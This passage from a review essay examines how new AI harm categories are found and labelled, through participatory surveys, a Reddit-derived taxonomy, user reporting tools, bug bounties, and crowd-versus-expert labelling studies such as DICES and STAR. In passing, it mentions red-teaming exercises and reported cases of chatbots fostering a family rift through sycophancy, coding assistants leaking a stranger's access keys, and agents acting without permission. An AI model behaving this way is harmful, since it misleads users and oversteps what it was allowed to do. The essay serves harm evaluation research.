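Participants wrote 44 of the 136 statements in the final pool, including all of the top five. If a statement's rank had nothing to do with who wrote it, that would happen only about 0.3% of the time. A vote on only the prepared statements would have left out what people cared about most.

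But people cared more about understanding and governing AI than about particular types of output. The winning statement was that people should fully understand what AI models are and how they work, and should be wary of relying on something they don't understand. The runner-up was a call for sufficient regulation. When the organisers sorted all 136 statements into 15 categories, those about oversight, understanding and governance scored highest on average. Misuse, which included misinformation and hate speech, was the highest-ranked category of risk.

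The unfinished sentence "I want to make sure" partly explains this result, because it prompts people to say what someone should do rather than what could go wrong. Voting in pairs also favours general statements. Almost nobody objects to ensuring that AI "is used to help (not hurt) people", which tied for third place. If one participant in ten has experienced a particular harm, and only those people would choose it over a general statement, the harm loses nine of every ten such votes. A wiki-survey accepts new proposals but ranks rare ones low, much as a majority vote would, so anyone looking for new harms should also read the bottom of the list.

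The organisers also rejected statements they could not act on, including one saying that humankind shouldn't be dabbling in AI at all. That made sense for a consultation meant to produce tests for language models, but it excluded the most basic objection from the vote, so the ranking can't show how many people shared it.

The exercise came closest to producing a testable category when the organisers invited six participants to talk with OpenAI. One, who used ChatGPT daily, worried that people would lose the ability to form their own opinions, as they had stopped memorising routes once they had GPS. She saw herself becoming dependent in the same way. Drawing on such comments, the Collective Intelligence Project defined over-reliance as less human involvement in decisions, uncritical acceptance of a model's answers, and neglect of other sources. It recommended that companies build tests for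 over-reliance.

Over-reliance came up in all three US surveys, though it is not among AILuminate's twelve categories. Researchers were already studying it, but the surveys used separate samples and asked different questions, so their agreement carries some weight.

### When the list has no room for the answer

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) did not let raters add anything in *ECHO*. They studied which harms people associate with different biases in AI systems, such as training data that leaves out part of the population. They used ChatGPT-4 to help write 40 short fictional scenarios about medical diagnosis and hiring. Each combined a type of bias with the viewpoint of someone involved, such as a patient, a job applicant or a developer.

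The raters were 251 students at two European universities, most of them in computer science or related fields. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, each student read two vignettes and chose up to two harms per vignette from an expert list. The researchers pooled the students' answers with ChatGPT-4's. Each vignette received about 16 answers on average, so the model's choice could change a close result.

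The main summary included a harm if at least half of the raters chose it. If none reached half, it included the most popular harm and any within five percentage points of it. For a patient diagnosed by a system with a badly fitted model, 80% of raters chose diminished health and well-being. Like other closed labelling with a majority threshold, this method can leave out harms that few raters notice, but the researchers also report the full counts, which include the less popular choices.

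A fixed list can conceal what raters mean, as the answers about hospitals show. For four of the five biases, at least half of the raters said that a faulty diagnostic system would diminish the hospital's "health and well-being". A hospital has no health of its own, and Tantalaki and colleagues interpret the choice as damage to its reputation, which was not on the list. They may be right, but the raters could equally have been thinking of the patients. Raters could probably have clarified this in a text box, and their answers might have shown that the expert list lacked a category.

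Statistical tests couldn't correct for the unclear answers. The researchers looked for harms that raters chose more often for one bias than for the others. In vignettes about the developer of a hiring system, the test linked "technology-facilitated violence" to unrepresentative training data (p = 0.004), although only 12% of raters, or about two people, had chosen it. The researchers warn that students sometimes chose this harm when a vignette contained no violence, so the result may reflect a misunderstanding.

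### From a prediction to a harm category

None of these participants had to show that a real model produced the harm they described. About 17 of Mun and colleagues' participants named human extinction as a possible result of misuse, and no survey can establish whether they were right. Survey answers can suggest where to look for harms, but they are weaker evidence than complaints from people who saw the output that caused harm.

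One of Mun and colleagues' participants hoped that AI would help them handle social situations, and feared that if it worked badly it would harm their relationships and perhaps lead to ostracism. The harm they feared is close to what happened to the woman who lost her sister. A tester could follow up on this suggestion, but would first have to work out what the model would do wrong, because the participant didn't say.

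The researchers categorized the answer as "social isolation", a label that also fits someone who talks to a chatbot all day and stops seeing friends. Those two harms need different tests, but anyone who read only the percentages would not know that the category might include both.

How researchers code survey answers can also make a familiar problem look new. After reading their participants' answers, Li and colleagues added over-reliance, poor output, parroting and badly written prompts to the expert taxonomy as new failure modes. But the taxonomy already had a failure mode for systems that don't meet users' expectations, and the definition they gave their experts listed parroting as an example. Much of the poor output could arguably have gone there too. From the same answers, a stricter coder would have reported two new failure modes instead of four.

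A second team of coders could test how much such findings depend on who sorts the answers by sorting them again without knowing which harms the first team had called new. This is possible for Mun and colleagues' survey because they published every participant's answers.

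## New categories from the reports of ordinary users

Survey participants mostly describe harms they imagine, whereas people who complain about an AI product have usually used it, often for months and for their own purposes. But their reports of harm are scattered across the internet and mixed with complaints about prices. Some researchers have collected existing public posts, and others have tried to give users better ways to report harms.

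### Sorting 5.7 million Reddit posts

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, October 2026) presents a taxonomy of AI harms based on posts that Reddit users wrote unprompted and without pay. Most of the team work at Google.

The team chose the 1,000 subreddits where posts about AI harms made up the largest share in May and June 2026. They collected 5.7 million posts written there between January 2025 and June 2026, leaving out the comments underneath. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, an inexpensive language model from Google, then processed the posts in four steps:

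1. **Filter.** The model decided whether each post described a harm from AI or a distressing worry about one. It kept 575,000 posts.
2. **Summary.** It labelled each remaining post by, for example, whom the harm affected and how serious the author thought it was. It then wrote a summary of two or three sentences.
3. **Merging.** It extracted 1.6 million short topics from the summaries, such as "API token leaks", and merged similar ones until about 43,000 remained. It sorted the 20,000 most common into a taxonomy and wrote the definitions.
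4. **Assignment.** It reread each post in full and assigned it to every category that fitted.

The result was 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The model had no expert list to start from in the merging step. Computing cost about $3,500, less than two weeks' pay for many of the experts who write taxonomies by hand.

Two researchers checked samples from the main steps. For the filter, they read 50 posts that the model kept and 50 that it rejected. Precision, the share of kept posts that concerned an AI harm, was 0.70 (35 of 50). Recall, the share of all harm posts in the sample that the model kept, was 0.97 (35 of 36), so the model wrongly rejected one harm post.

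The recall figure is probably too high for the full collection, because the sample contained equal numbers of kept and rejected posts, while the filter rejected nine posts in ten. One of the 50 rejected posts in the sample was a mistake. At that rate, the filter would have wrongly rejected about 100,000 of the roughly 5.2 million posts it rejected overall. It correctly kept about 400,000 (70% of 575,000), so its recall would be about 80%. A single mistake is very weak evidence, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. At 70% precision, about 170,000 posts in the final dataset would not concern an AI harm. Rowe and colleagues accepted this because they didn't want to discard unusual harms, and they relied on later steps to remove irrelevant posts.

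The researchers judged 93 of 100 summaries factual and 96 complete. Label assignment was harder to check. On 60 posts with 129 labels, the researchers eventually agreed that 89.2% of the labels were correct. Before discussing their differences, they had agreed on whether all, some or none of a post's labels were correct for only 43 of the 60 posts (71.7%). Cohen's kappa was 0.31. Gwet's AC1, which Rowe and colleagues prefer, was 0.645. It is a similar measure that falls less when one answer is much more common than the others. The 89.2% therefore depends on how two people settled their disagreements on the other 17 posts, and it doesn't count labels the model missed.

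### What Reddit users complained about

The table shows how many posts the model assigned to each category. A post could belong to several.

| Category | Posts | Example of a subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| User frustration | 259,820 | Subscription and paywall friction |
| Hallucinations and inaccuracies | 94,005 | Errors in calculation |
| Psychological distress | 82,024 | Grief over a discontinued or altered AI companion |
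| Technical glitches and outages | 80,345 | Lost conversation history |
| Platform governance | 77,704 | Wrongful account bans |
| Privacy violations | 73,815 | Surveillance and tracking |
| Bias and unfairness | 70,157 | Unfair management of gig workers by algorithm |
| Financial harm | 65,094 | Fraud and impersonation |
| Autonomous agents and devices | 50,670 | Agents acting without permission |
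| Misleading content | 45,170 | Deepfakes |
| Cybersecurity | 14,181 | Leaked passwords and access keys |
| Intellectual property | 9,157 | Imitation of an artist's style |

Much of this would be of little use for safety testing. The largest category consists mainly of routine complaints about products, and Rowe and colleagues suggest that policymakers give it lower priority. Another 21,629 posts were labeled "Other". These would be a sensible place to look for unfamiliar harms, but the study doesn't describe their contents.

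The counts include both harms that happened and harms that people feared. The largest privacy subcategory, with 36,045 posts, is called exposure and leaks of personal information. In one of these posts, a user who had used a chatbot as a therapist and then deleted the account was terrified that the conversations would leak, but nothing had leaked. A developer who read the count as 36,045 leaks would be misled.

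Two researchers compared the finished Reddit taxonomy with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository to find gaps. The taxonomy fully covered 13 subdomains, partly covered eight and missed three: environmental harm, the concentration of power, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. One of the partly covered subdomains combines cyberattacks with weapons, and the taxonomy did not cover weapons.

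Rowe and colleagues attribute these gaps to the way people use Reddit. More than 70% of the posts described harm to the person posting, and few people can trace a polluted river or a weakened democracy to a particular chatbot. The researchers' procedure probably contributed too. The filter accepted hypothetical harms only if the person posting was clearly distressed, so a calm argument that AI could concentrate power would not qualify. The merging step then dropped the roughly 23,000 least common topics. The team did find some posts about the missing subjects, but too few to form separate categories.

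That last rule can lose rare harms, as can Cascade's deletion of categories with a single item. A person could read a random sample of the dropped topics in a few days.

### Testing the claim of novelty

Rowe and colleagues name four harms that they say the MIT taxonomy lacks: algorithms that treat gig workers unfairly, the use of customers' data to train models without their consent, the burden on staff when managers adopt AI too early, and grief over discontinued AI companions. But their own comparison undermines the first three examples. They match the subcategory about gig workers with two MIT subdomains, one on unequal performance across groups and one on inequality and job quality. They also match the subcategories that contain the posts about training data and premature adoption with MIT subdomains. These three harms are finer divisions of subjects the experts already had, as one would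 expect when comparing a list of 47 subcategories with a list of 24.

The researchers compared only the names and descriptions of the subdomains. Some individual risks in MIT's repository may describe the same harms in as much detail as the Reddit taxonomy does.

The four types of privacy harm raise the same problem. They are exposed personal information, surveillance, training on people's data without consent, and leaks of commercially sensitive material. In one post about such a leak, a coding assistant began describing a stranger's project, including access keys and internal web addresses. Rowe and colleagues object that expert taxonomies often treat privacy as a single category. That is a fair criticism of short lists, but MLCommons' draft on AI agents alone has 25 privacy risks. The four types are still useful to testers, because checking whether a model reveals a stranger's access keys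 requires a different test from checking for a hidden setting that allows training on private email.

Of the four subcategories, grief over AI companions is the most likely to be new. It is the only one with no match in the comparison with MIT's list, and Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. The model assigned 8,477 posts to it, about 1.5% of the total, and the largest surges came when OpenAI withdrew a popular model. Some users wrote as if a friend had died. Others rejected that description and only wanted a familiar tone of voice back, so the subcategory probably combines bereavement with disappointment over a product.

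However, researchers knew about this harm long before October 2026. In December 2024, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) reported that users of Replika, a companion app, expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, and that they expected to mourn only a pet more. A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), adds that the same researchers found no such difference for disappointment, which suggests the users were describing something closer to grief. The review also describes a comparison of Reddit posts about two real changes, Replika's removal of erotic roleplay and OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Replika's users expressed more sadness and were more likely to write that their companion was completely gone.

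Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, had already studied discontinued companions through posts on five subreddits and proposed gentler ways for companies to end such relationships. In September, *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) proposed a framework for assessing the risk based on what had changed, why it had changed, and what made the loss easier or harder to bear. Specialists were therefore already writing about the harm while general lists omitted it. Some of them had learned about it from Reddit users, so ordinary people still deserve much of the credit for identifying it.

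Grief over AI companions also fits awkwardly among categories of harmful output. Shutting a companion down produces no output for a tester to examine, so that decision belongs in a review of company policy. If an update changes the companion's personality, a tester could compare its replies before and after. Grief meets two conditions for a new category, because it is missing from AILuminate's list and is not a subtype of anything on it. But it meets the condition of helping testers write prompts only when the companion still exists.

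### Who made the categories

Users supplied the experiences for the taxonomy, which Rowe and colleagues describe as built entirely from the bottom up, but none of them proposed a category or saw the finished list. Gemini named and defined the categories. The researchers decided what counted as harm, wrote the instructions, and chose which results to examine closely. For example, they found the problem of premature AI adoption by reading posts that Gemini had assigned to a subcategory about exaggerated marketing.

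The taxonomy shows signs of the language model's influence. The researchers allowed between two and eight subcategories per category, yet eleven of the twelve categories have four, and the other has three. This uniformity more plausibly comes from the model's tendency to produce evenly sized lists than from the problems people have with AI, and another model might have grouped those problems differently.

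Expert lists may have shaped the result too. The labels in the summary step were based partly on earlier classifications of AI harms, and the model wrote its topics from those summaries. Gemini's training data probably also included expert taxonomies, so some overlap with MIT's list was to be expected.

The case of the woman whose chatbot turned her against her sister shows how a harm could be lost between the topics the model extracted and the 47 subcategories. One topic was "sycophancy and excessive agreement", which is close to what went wrong in her conversations. But none of the subcategories is about sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear. The nearest one is about addiction and over-reliance, and its definition covers only compulsive use and attachment, neither of which was her problem.

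Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how a human team would have divided the same posts. They recommend using the taxonomy to find subjects for closer study, which seems right. Repeating the merging step with a different model would show which categories depend on the model used, and at these prices there is little reason not to do it.

### WeAudit and the problem of explaining a harm

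Reddit posts often lack the details a developer needs. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a website for users to investigate and report harms from image generators. The researchers first watched 11 people aged 18 to 80 test an image generator. All 11 struggled to explain what was harmful about a picture, even when they sensed that something was wrong. One compared pictures of "rich people" and "poor people" and noticed that the poor people all dressed alike, but couldn't say why this was a problem.

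A list of known harms helped people start but also narrowed their search. Two participants looked at only the first few examples and wrote similar prompts. Another warned that a taxonomy could stifle people's creativity if they felt pushed into a category.

The finished website takes users through several stages:

1. A user enters two prompts and compares the pictures side by side. For ideas, she can look at examples from expert audits or see which harms other users have reported most and least.
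2. If she finds something harmful, she describes what she saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like.
3. She tags the type of harm and the group affected, either from a menu or with a new tag of her own.
4. Other users discuss the report in a forum, and a further group judges whether it is clear and its reasoning understandable.

Users can choose a category from a fixed list or propose a new tag, so they don't have to force a harm that isn't listed into an existing category.

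For the main study, 45 students at a US university used the website for 40 minutes and submitted 164 reports. About three quarters of the reports compared two prompts. One student thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" looked fine until seeing the much higher-quality pictures of "Indian people", a difference that no single picture would have revealed. The study had no control group without the comparison feature, so it can't show how many harms the students would have found anyway.

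The reports covered a narrow range of harms. Of the tags for affected groups, 37% were race and 32% were gender. Of the tags for types of harm, 56% were stereotyping and 24% were the erasure of social groups. The range was narrow even though the website showed which topics others had neglected, which 12 students said had encouraged them to explore something different. The introductory talk on bias and harm and the examples from experts may have steered the students. Those who looked at more examples submitted more reports for each prompt they tried, but the most enthusiastic often wrote close variations on what they had seen. Deng and colleagues report no new harm category. They do conclude that the students found biases nobody had detected before, which is plausible for particular pictures.

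The team paid 84 crowdworkers on Prolific to check the reports. On average, about 80% of them understood why a user had reported an output as harmful. Most of the rest found the report unclear. But in a few cases, every member of the research team understood the harm while most of the crowdworkers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that the users who wrote those reports came from minority groups with few members among the crowdworkers. If so, a majority vote would have discarded their reports, like the stereotype reports in Adversarial Nibbler.

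### What practitioners made of the reports

Deng and colleagues then showed the reports to ten people who evaluate generative AI for a living, mostly at large US technology companies. All ten found them useful, and several particularly valued the answers about why an output was harmful and to whom. Five thought the forum discussions could supplement the majority votes their teams relied on, because people who disagreed explained why.

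The practitioners also wanted help deciding what to fix first. Several said they would look for reports that had surprised other users, and one explained that surprise could predict which problems would attract attention on Twitter. Deng and colleagues object that this puts the company's reputation ahead of the people affected. A harm that a minority has complained about for years may surprise nobody and so stay near the bottom of the list.

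None of these practitioners had to act on a report, and most of the students' reports were unrelated to the practitioners' products. Their enthusiasm is good evidence that professionals can understand what users write in such a form, but much weaker evidence that companies would change anything. Paying users would also be difficult, because the students tried about five sets of prompts for each report they submitted. A company that paid only for reports would leave most of that work unpaid, while paying for time could reward people who only pretended to search.

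### Coordinated flaw reporting

A user who has written a good report still needs to send it to someone who can act on it. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (March 2025), Longpre and Appel proposed a system modelled on the reporting of software security holes. A standard form would record which AI system was involved, what happened, how to reproduce it and which policy it violated. A central office would pass the report to every company concerned, since a flaw in one model often exists in others. Companies would pay for some discoveries and promise not to sue people who tested their products in good faith.

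More than a year later, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and found little coordination. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Some systems accepted only security problems and others only incidents that had already caused harm, and it was often unclear which problems belonged where. Many of the AI researchers the team consulted didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Ordinary users are probably even less aware of them.

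The team's own form, FLARE-AI, accepts every kind of flaw. It defines a flaw as something that allows the violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Because the policy can be implicit, users can report new harms without finding a written company rule against them. Only six fields are compulsory, and three yes-or-no questions, including whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, determine which other questions appear. Users can send the same report to several developers and public databases at once.

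The woman who lost contact with her sister could submit her complaint through this form, an option most of the other systems don't offer. She would still have to choose from a fixed list of harm types based on the AIAAIC taxonomy, so the recipient might learn more from her free-text description than from her choice. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers, who reported real flaws they had found. The team has not yet measured whether the form leads more people to report, and the tests provide little evidence of how someone without technical training would manage.

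### Who stays silent

Each of these channels attracts a particular group. Reddit's users are younger, more often male and American, and better educated than the general population. The WeAudit users in the main study were students, and the people who tried FLARE-AI were security specialists. Older people, those who write in languages other than English, and those without much time are probably missing from all three.

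Many people also don't know that an AI system has harmed them. One Reddit user spent nearly an hour recording interview answers, received a rejection within five minutes of submitting them, and concluded that an AI had judged their expressions and tone of voice. The user may be right, but was guessing from the speed of the reply. An applicant rejected a week later would have had no reason to suspect an AI, and so nothing to report. User reports are good evidence of what someone experienced, but they are much weaker evidence of the cause.

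The same problem could keep the quarrel between the sisters out of the Reddit data. If the woman believed her sister had caused the break, she might ask for advice in a forum about families without mentioning the chatbot. The filter removed posts that didn't refer to an AI tool, and a forum where few people discuss AI would probably not be among the 1,000 in the study. To recognise the harm, she would have to reread two months of messages and notice how the chatbot had influenced her, and people who don't recognise a harm can't report it through any channel.

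Embarrassment and fear may keep others from reporting. A person who has confided in a chatbot about intrusive thoughts may not want to send the conversation to the company as evidence. Reddit lets people post under invented names, which probably explains why some of its posts are so frank. But nine of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues studied don't allow anonymity.

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and what triage discards

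Companies can't investigate every complaint, so experts triage incoming reports, sorting them and rejecting those that fall outside the rules. The rules largely determine whether a report can lead to a new category. OpenAI (2026) published its rules on 25 March, when it opened a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for finding safety problems that don't count as ordinary security holes.

The listed problems include attacks that hijack an AI agent (which must be reproducible), leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, and ways around account bans. A report of potentially harmful behavior by one of OpenAI's agents that isn't on the list can also qualify if it shows "plausible and material harm". For example, a report that an agent quietly passed a user's calendar to another program might qualify, even if nobody at OpenAI had thought of that harm.

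This clause applies only to agents. OpenAI considers other unlisted flaws case by case, and each must have a direct path to user harm and a specific step that would fix it. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, although it sometimes runs private contests for particular subjects such as biological risks. It also excludes replies that break its content policy but have no demonstrable effect on safety, such as rude language.

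These rules are reasonable for a company that has to pay for each valid report, since people could otherwise submit thousands of rude replies. But requiring a specific fix favours harms that engineers already know how to repair. The sister's case would probably be rejected, because the chatbot was not acting as an agent and no single setting would have prevented the quarrel. A report of grief over a withdrawn companion would be rejected too, because the company withdrew the companion on purpose. Both harms are easier to describe than to fix, and the same may be true of many harms that nobody has listed yet.

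A company could keep its payment rules and still learn from the reports it rejects. Each month, someone outside the triage team could read a random sample of them, as Rowe's team did with the posts their filter had rejected, and check whether any describe a harm missing from the company's list. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive, so outsiders can't currently do this themselves.

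## Checking crowd consensus against expert labels

User reports can suggest a harm category, but developers need people to label a model's outputs to measure how often it produces that harm. Experts are expensive, so researchers often have crowd raters label everything and experts label only a sample, then compare the two sets of labels on that sample. This works when the category has a definition that experts can apply. A newly proposed harm has no expert labels yet, so researchers need other evidence that it is real.

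### The standard check

A typical check has four steps:

1. Several crowd raters label each output separately, using the same written definitions.
2. The researcher combines their answers with a consensus rule chosen in advance. This can be a majority vote, or a method like Dawid and Skene's that estimates each rater's error rates.
3. Experts label a sample of the outputs without seeing the crowd's answers. The crowd raters don't know which outputs are in the sample.
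4. The researcher compares the two sets of labels, one category at a time.

For each category, sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of the experts' cases that the crowd found. Specificity is the share of all other outputs that the crowd kept out of the category.

Suppose a crowd sorts 1,000 chatbot replies into three groups, and experts label all of them too.

| Expert label | Crowd: no harm | Crowd: violent crimes | Crowd: self-harm | Total |
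|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 776 | 22 | 2 | 800 |
| Violent crimes | 9 | 171 | 0 | 180 |
| Self-harm | 16 | 1 | 3 | 20 |

The crowd agrees with the experts on 950 of the 1,000 replies (776 + 171 + 3), an overall accuracy of 95%. Its sensitivity for violent crimes is also 95%. For self-harm, its specificity is 99.8% (978 of 980), but its sensitivity is only 15% (3 of 20). If the raters had put the five replies they labeled self-harm under "no harm" instead, overall accuracy would have barely changed, to 94.9%.

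Even the 15% is uncertain, because it rests on 20 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. Real samples often contain even fewer cases. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two clinicians rated 94 items from mental-health conversations with chatbots, and their agreement figure for the medication rule depended on just five positive items. The researchers rightly marked that figure as fragile.

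One remedy is to give the experts more outputs likely to contain the rare harm. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), experts rated 375 chatbot replies for safety without knowing which model had written them or how an automated judge had scored them. The researchers took between 31 and 47 replies from each of the judge's ten score levels, so the sample contained plenty of both apparently safe and apparently harmful replies.

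A sample like this no longer resembles the full collection, so the researcher has to correct for the difference. As with the filter for Reddit posts, one mistake among the sampled outputs that the crowd judged harmless can represent many more among those the experts never read.

### The model from wildlife surveys

Wildlife researchers have a well-established version of this check. Volunteers for MammalWeb, a British project, identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. In *Increasing citizen scientist accuracy with artificial intelligence on UK camera-trap data*, Sharpe, Hill and colleagues (2025) compared users who had registered on the project's website with anonymous visitors who used touch screens in a Newcastle museum in 2019. Most of the visitors had probably come to see a dinosaur cast.

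Both groups classified the same 4,849 photo sequences. On average, about seven registered users and eight visitors looked at each one. The consensus was the species with the most votes. Researchers connected with the project provided the expert labels.

| | Registered users | Anonymous visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers that were correct | 94% | 55% |
| Consensus answers that were correct | 97% | 71% |
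| Votes needed for a 95% chance that the consensus is correct | 6 | 12 |

Voting helped the visitors more than the registered users, but with the same number of votes, the odds that the visitors' consensus was correct were still 86% lower. Sharpe and colleagues attribute the gap to the registered users' greater interest in the task. A developer therefore can't assume that the number of raters needed in one project will be enough with a different crowd.

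The registered users' consensus was also less accurate than it would have been if their errors were independent. A majority of three independent raters who are each right 94% of the time would be right 99% of the time, and a majority of seven almost always. The consensus was right only 97% of the time, probably because a blurred or half-hidden animal misleads most people who look at it.

The answer "nothing" was especially unreliable. Volunteers often gave it when the experts could see an animal, perhaps because they preferred it to guessing from a blurry shape. Crowd raters who are unsure about a chatbot reply may choose "no harm" for the same reason, and an "unsure" button would help to distinguish them from raters who judged the reply harmless.

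The category "horse" had a different problem. Domestic horses often stood in the background while a wild animal in front triggered the camera. The experts recorded both animals, but many volunteers apparently saw both and named only the one in front, so they were answering a slightly different question. Some disagreements about harm will have the same cause, for example if an expert labels a whole conversation and the crowd labels only its last reply.

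An AI model also classified the photographs, with 78% accuracy. When it agreed with the visitors' consensus, the shared answer was right 98% of the time, but they agreed on only 1,713 of the 4,849 sequences. Developers could similarly accept a harm label when the crowd and an automatic classifier agree, and send the rest to experts. But "nothing" was right less than 95% of the time even when people and the AI agreed on it. A harm that neither the crowd nor the classifier detects would pass as harmless, so experts should also read a sample of the outputs that both labelled harmless.

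### Why harms often lack a settled answer

The species of an animal in a photograph does not depend on who looks at it. If a crowd labels a fox as a cat, the label is wrong, and a sharper picture would show that. The list of species also changes slowly. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* contrasts the basic naming of plants and animals, where stability is desirable, with a list of AI harms, which has to change with the technology.

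Some harms resemble the wildlife case because the correct label doesn't depend on the raters' opinions. For example, a pharmacist can check whether a chatbot's answer contains a dangerous dose. On such subjects the crowd's opinion may be of little use, as with the weapons questions in Anthropic's exercise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that harm ratings for the same dangerous content could differ by 100 points depending on the prompt's wording.

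There is no more definitive reference for deciding whether a stereotype or a cruel joke is harmful. An expert's label records how one trained person applied a rule, and another may apply it differently. When the crowd disagrees with the expert, either may have missed the harm, or the rule may be unclear. The percentage of matching labels doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Crowd and expert labels in DICES

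*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides one of the few direct comparisons of crowd and expert safety labels for chatbot conversations. In conversations of up to five turns, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers, most of them at Google, recruited 123 raters in the United States and removed 19 for poor work. Each remaining rater judged all 350 conversations by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" counted as a rating of unsafe.

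A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a panel of five experts verified the label. The crowd's majority and the experts disagreed about 34% of the conversations, made up of 30% that only the experts called unsafe and 4% that only the crowd did.

The researchers had aimed for an even mix of safe and unsafe conversations. If the experts called exactly half of them unsafe, the crowd caught 40% of the unsafe conversations (sensitivity) and correctly passed 92% of the safe ones (specificity), for a Cohen's kappa of about 0.32. These are estimates, but they suggest that the majority vote of about 100 people missed more than half of what the experts considered unsafe.

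The majority rule probably explains part of this. A third of individual ratings were "unsafe", so many conversations that the crowd passed must have been rated unsafe by a sizeable minority. Because Aroyo and colleagues published every rating, a developer could test whether a lower threshold for "unsafe", such as 30% of raters, would match the experts better.

The experts' role explains another part. They worked for the company and wrote the raters' guidelines, so they knew how each rule was meant to apply. Their labels are a good standard for whether a conversation broke the company's rules, but a weaker one for whether it would harm someone.

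The 4% may be the most interesting result for finding new harms. In these conversations, about 14 in total, most of a large and varied crowd saw something unsafe and the people who write the rules did not. Some will be the crowd's mistakes, but an expert could read all 14 in an hour and look for harms that the guidelines left out.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Crowds can come much closer to an expert when the question is narrow. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 TikTok comments as anti-immigrant or not, without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.73. The expert disagreed on 3 of the 81 comments where the crowd was unanimous (96.3% agreement) and 11 of the 39 where it was split (71.8%), so sending only the split comments to an expert would have caught most of the disagreements.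 But the study had one expert, and people, not an AI model, wrote the comments.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked 637 people on Prolific to rate 1,000 images from Adversarial Nibbler that trained raters had already labelled. The researchers report that the public's judgements differed considerably from those of the trained raters. However, they had favoured images on which earlier opinions were most evenly split, so the result doesn't show how often the two groups would disagree about ordinary images.

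Other high agreement figures don't involve expert labels. In *BabelSafe* (2026), ten paid raters judged each item in a multilingual safety test whose labels came from a language model. Their answers matched the labels 81.6% of the time, but the figure was 72.6% for model responses, which the researchers had made deliberately borderline. Readers should check where the reference labels came from before using such a percentage.

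### STAR and the choice of raters

In DICES, the company's own staff supplied the reference labels. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) instead treats both professional training and experience of prejudice as expertise. The Google DeepMind team collected its data in January 2024, so the results describe an old model, but the method for producing labels is still useful.

In this exercise, 225 people in the United States tried to make a chatbot break a rule. For each conversation, a program generated instructions that specified the rule, how hard to push, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up facts. For hate speech and stereotypes, it also chose a target by ethnicity, gender, or both. Participants picked their own topics and were paid for their time, not for each attack. They produced 8,360 conversations, averaging about 16 turns each.

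The team then matched the annotators to the subject. Medical professionals judged conversations about medicine, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. When an attack targeted a demographic group, members of that group judged it. The labelling worked as follows:

1. Two annotators separately rated whether the chatbot had broken the rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not", and explained their reasons.
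2. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations.
3. This arbitrator gave a rating and reasons of their own, and the team kept all three ratings.

In the second step, two annotators could give opposite answers without an arbitrator seeing the conversation, because "probably broke the rule" and "probably didn't break the rule" are only one point apart.

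In their abstract, Weidinger and colleagues claim that STAR covers possible harms better, but their results are more modest. They mapped up to about 4,000 conversations each from STAR, Anthropic's 2022 exercise and the DEF CON event, and grouped them by subject into 20 clusters. The three largest clusters held 56% of STAR's conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. By this rough measure, STAR's attacks were the least spread out. Its advantage was control, because its largest clusters were about gender, race and medicine, as the instructions intended. The researchers conclude that STAR offers more deliberate targeting without extra clustering.

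The map also included 3,165 conversations in which real users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour. About 30% of these fell into a cluster on advice and recommendations, which contained only 1% of STAR's attacks and an even smaller share of the attacks from the other two exercises. Users can flag an answer for being useless, so not all of these conversations were harmful. Still, the gap supports the concern that red-teaming misses problems that ordinary users encounter.

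Members of the targeted group judged that the chatbot had probably or definitely broken the rule in 45% of conversations about hate speech and stereotypes. For annotators outside the group, the paper reports 30% in its text but 39% in its table. The table's figure is more credible because the table also lists the outsiders' rate as 41% for each of the two rules separately. The difference between the groups was clear for hate speech (50% against 41%) but could easily be chance for stereotypes (44% against 41%). Most conversations were rated only by group members or only by outsiders, so some of the gap may come from differences between the conversations. Attackers who belonged to the group they attacked were not significantly more or less successful than other attackers.

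Group members also objected more often to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders objected more often when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. Group members' higher rate of flagging doesn't prove that they were more accurate, because no independent label existed. Weidinger and colleagues give them priority partly because they are the people the hate speech would hurt. That choice is reasonable, but it is a judgement about whose opinion should count, which can't be settled by measuring accuracy.

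Agreement across all annotators was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 (as with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The written reasons explained some of the disagreement. For example, annotators differed over whether a story that contains a stereotype "promotes" it, and a developer could fix this by rewriting the rule. The arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of picking a side. However, the study didn't compare their verdicts with a simple vote or with an outside expert, so it can't show that arbitration made the labels more accurate.

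### The AIAAIC annotation test

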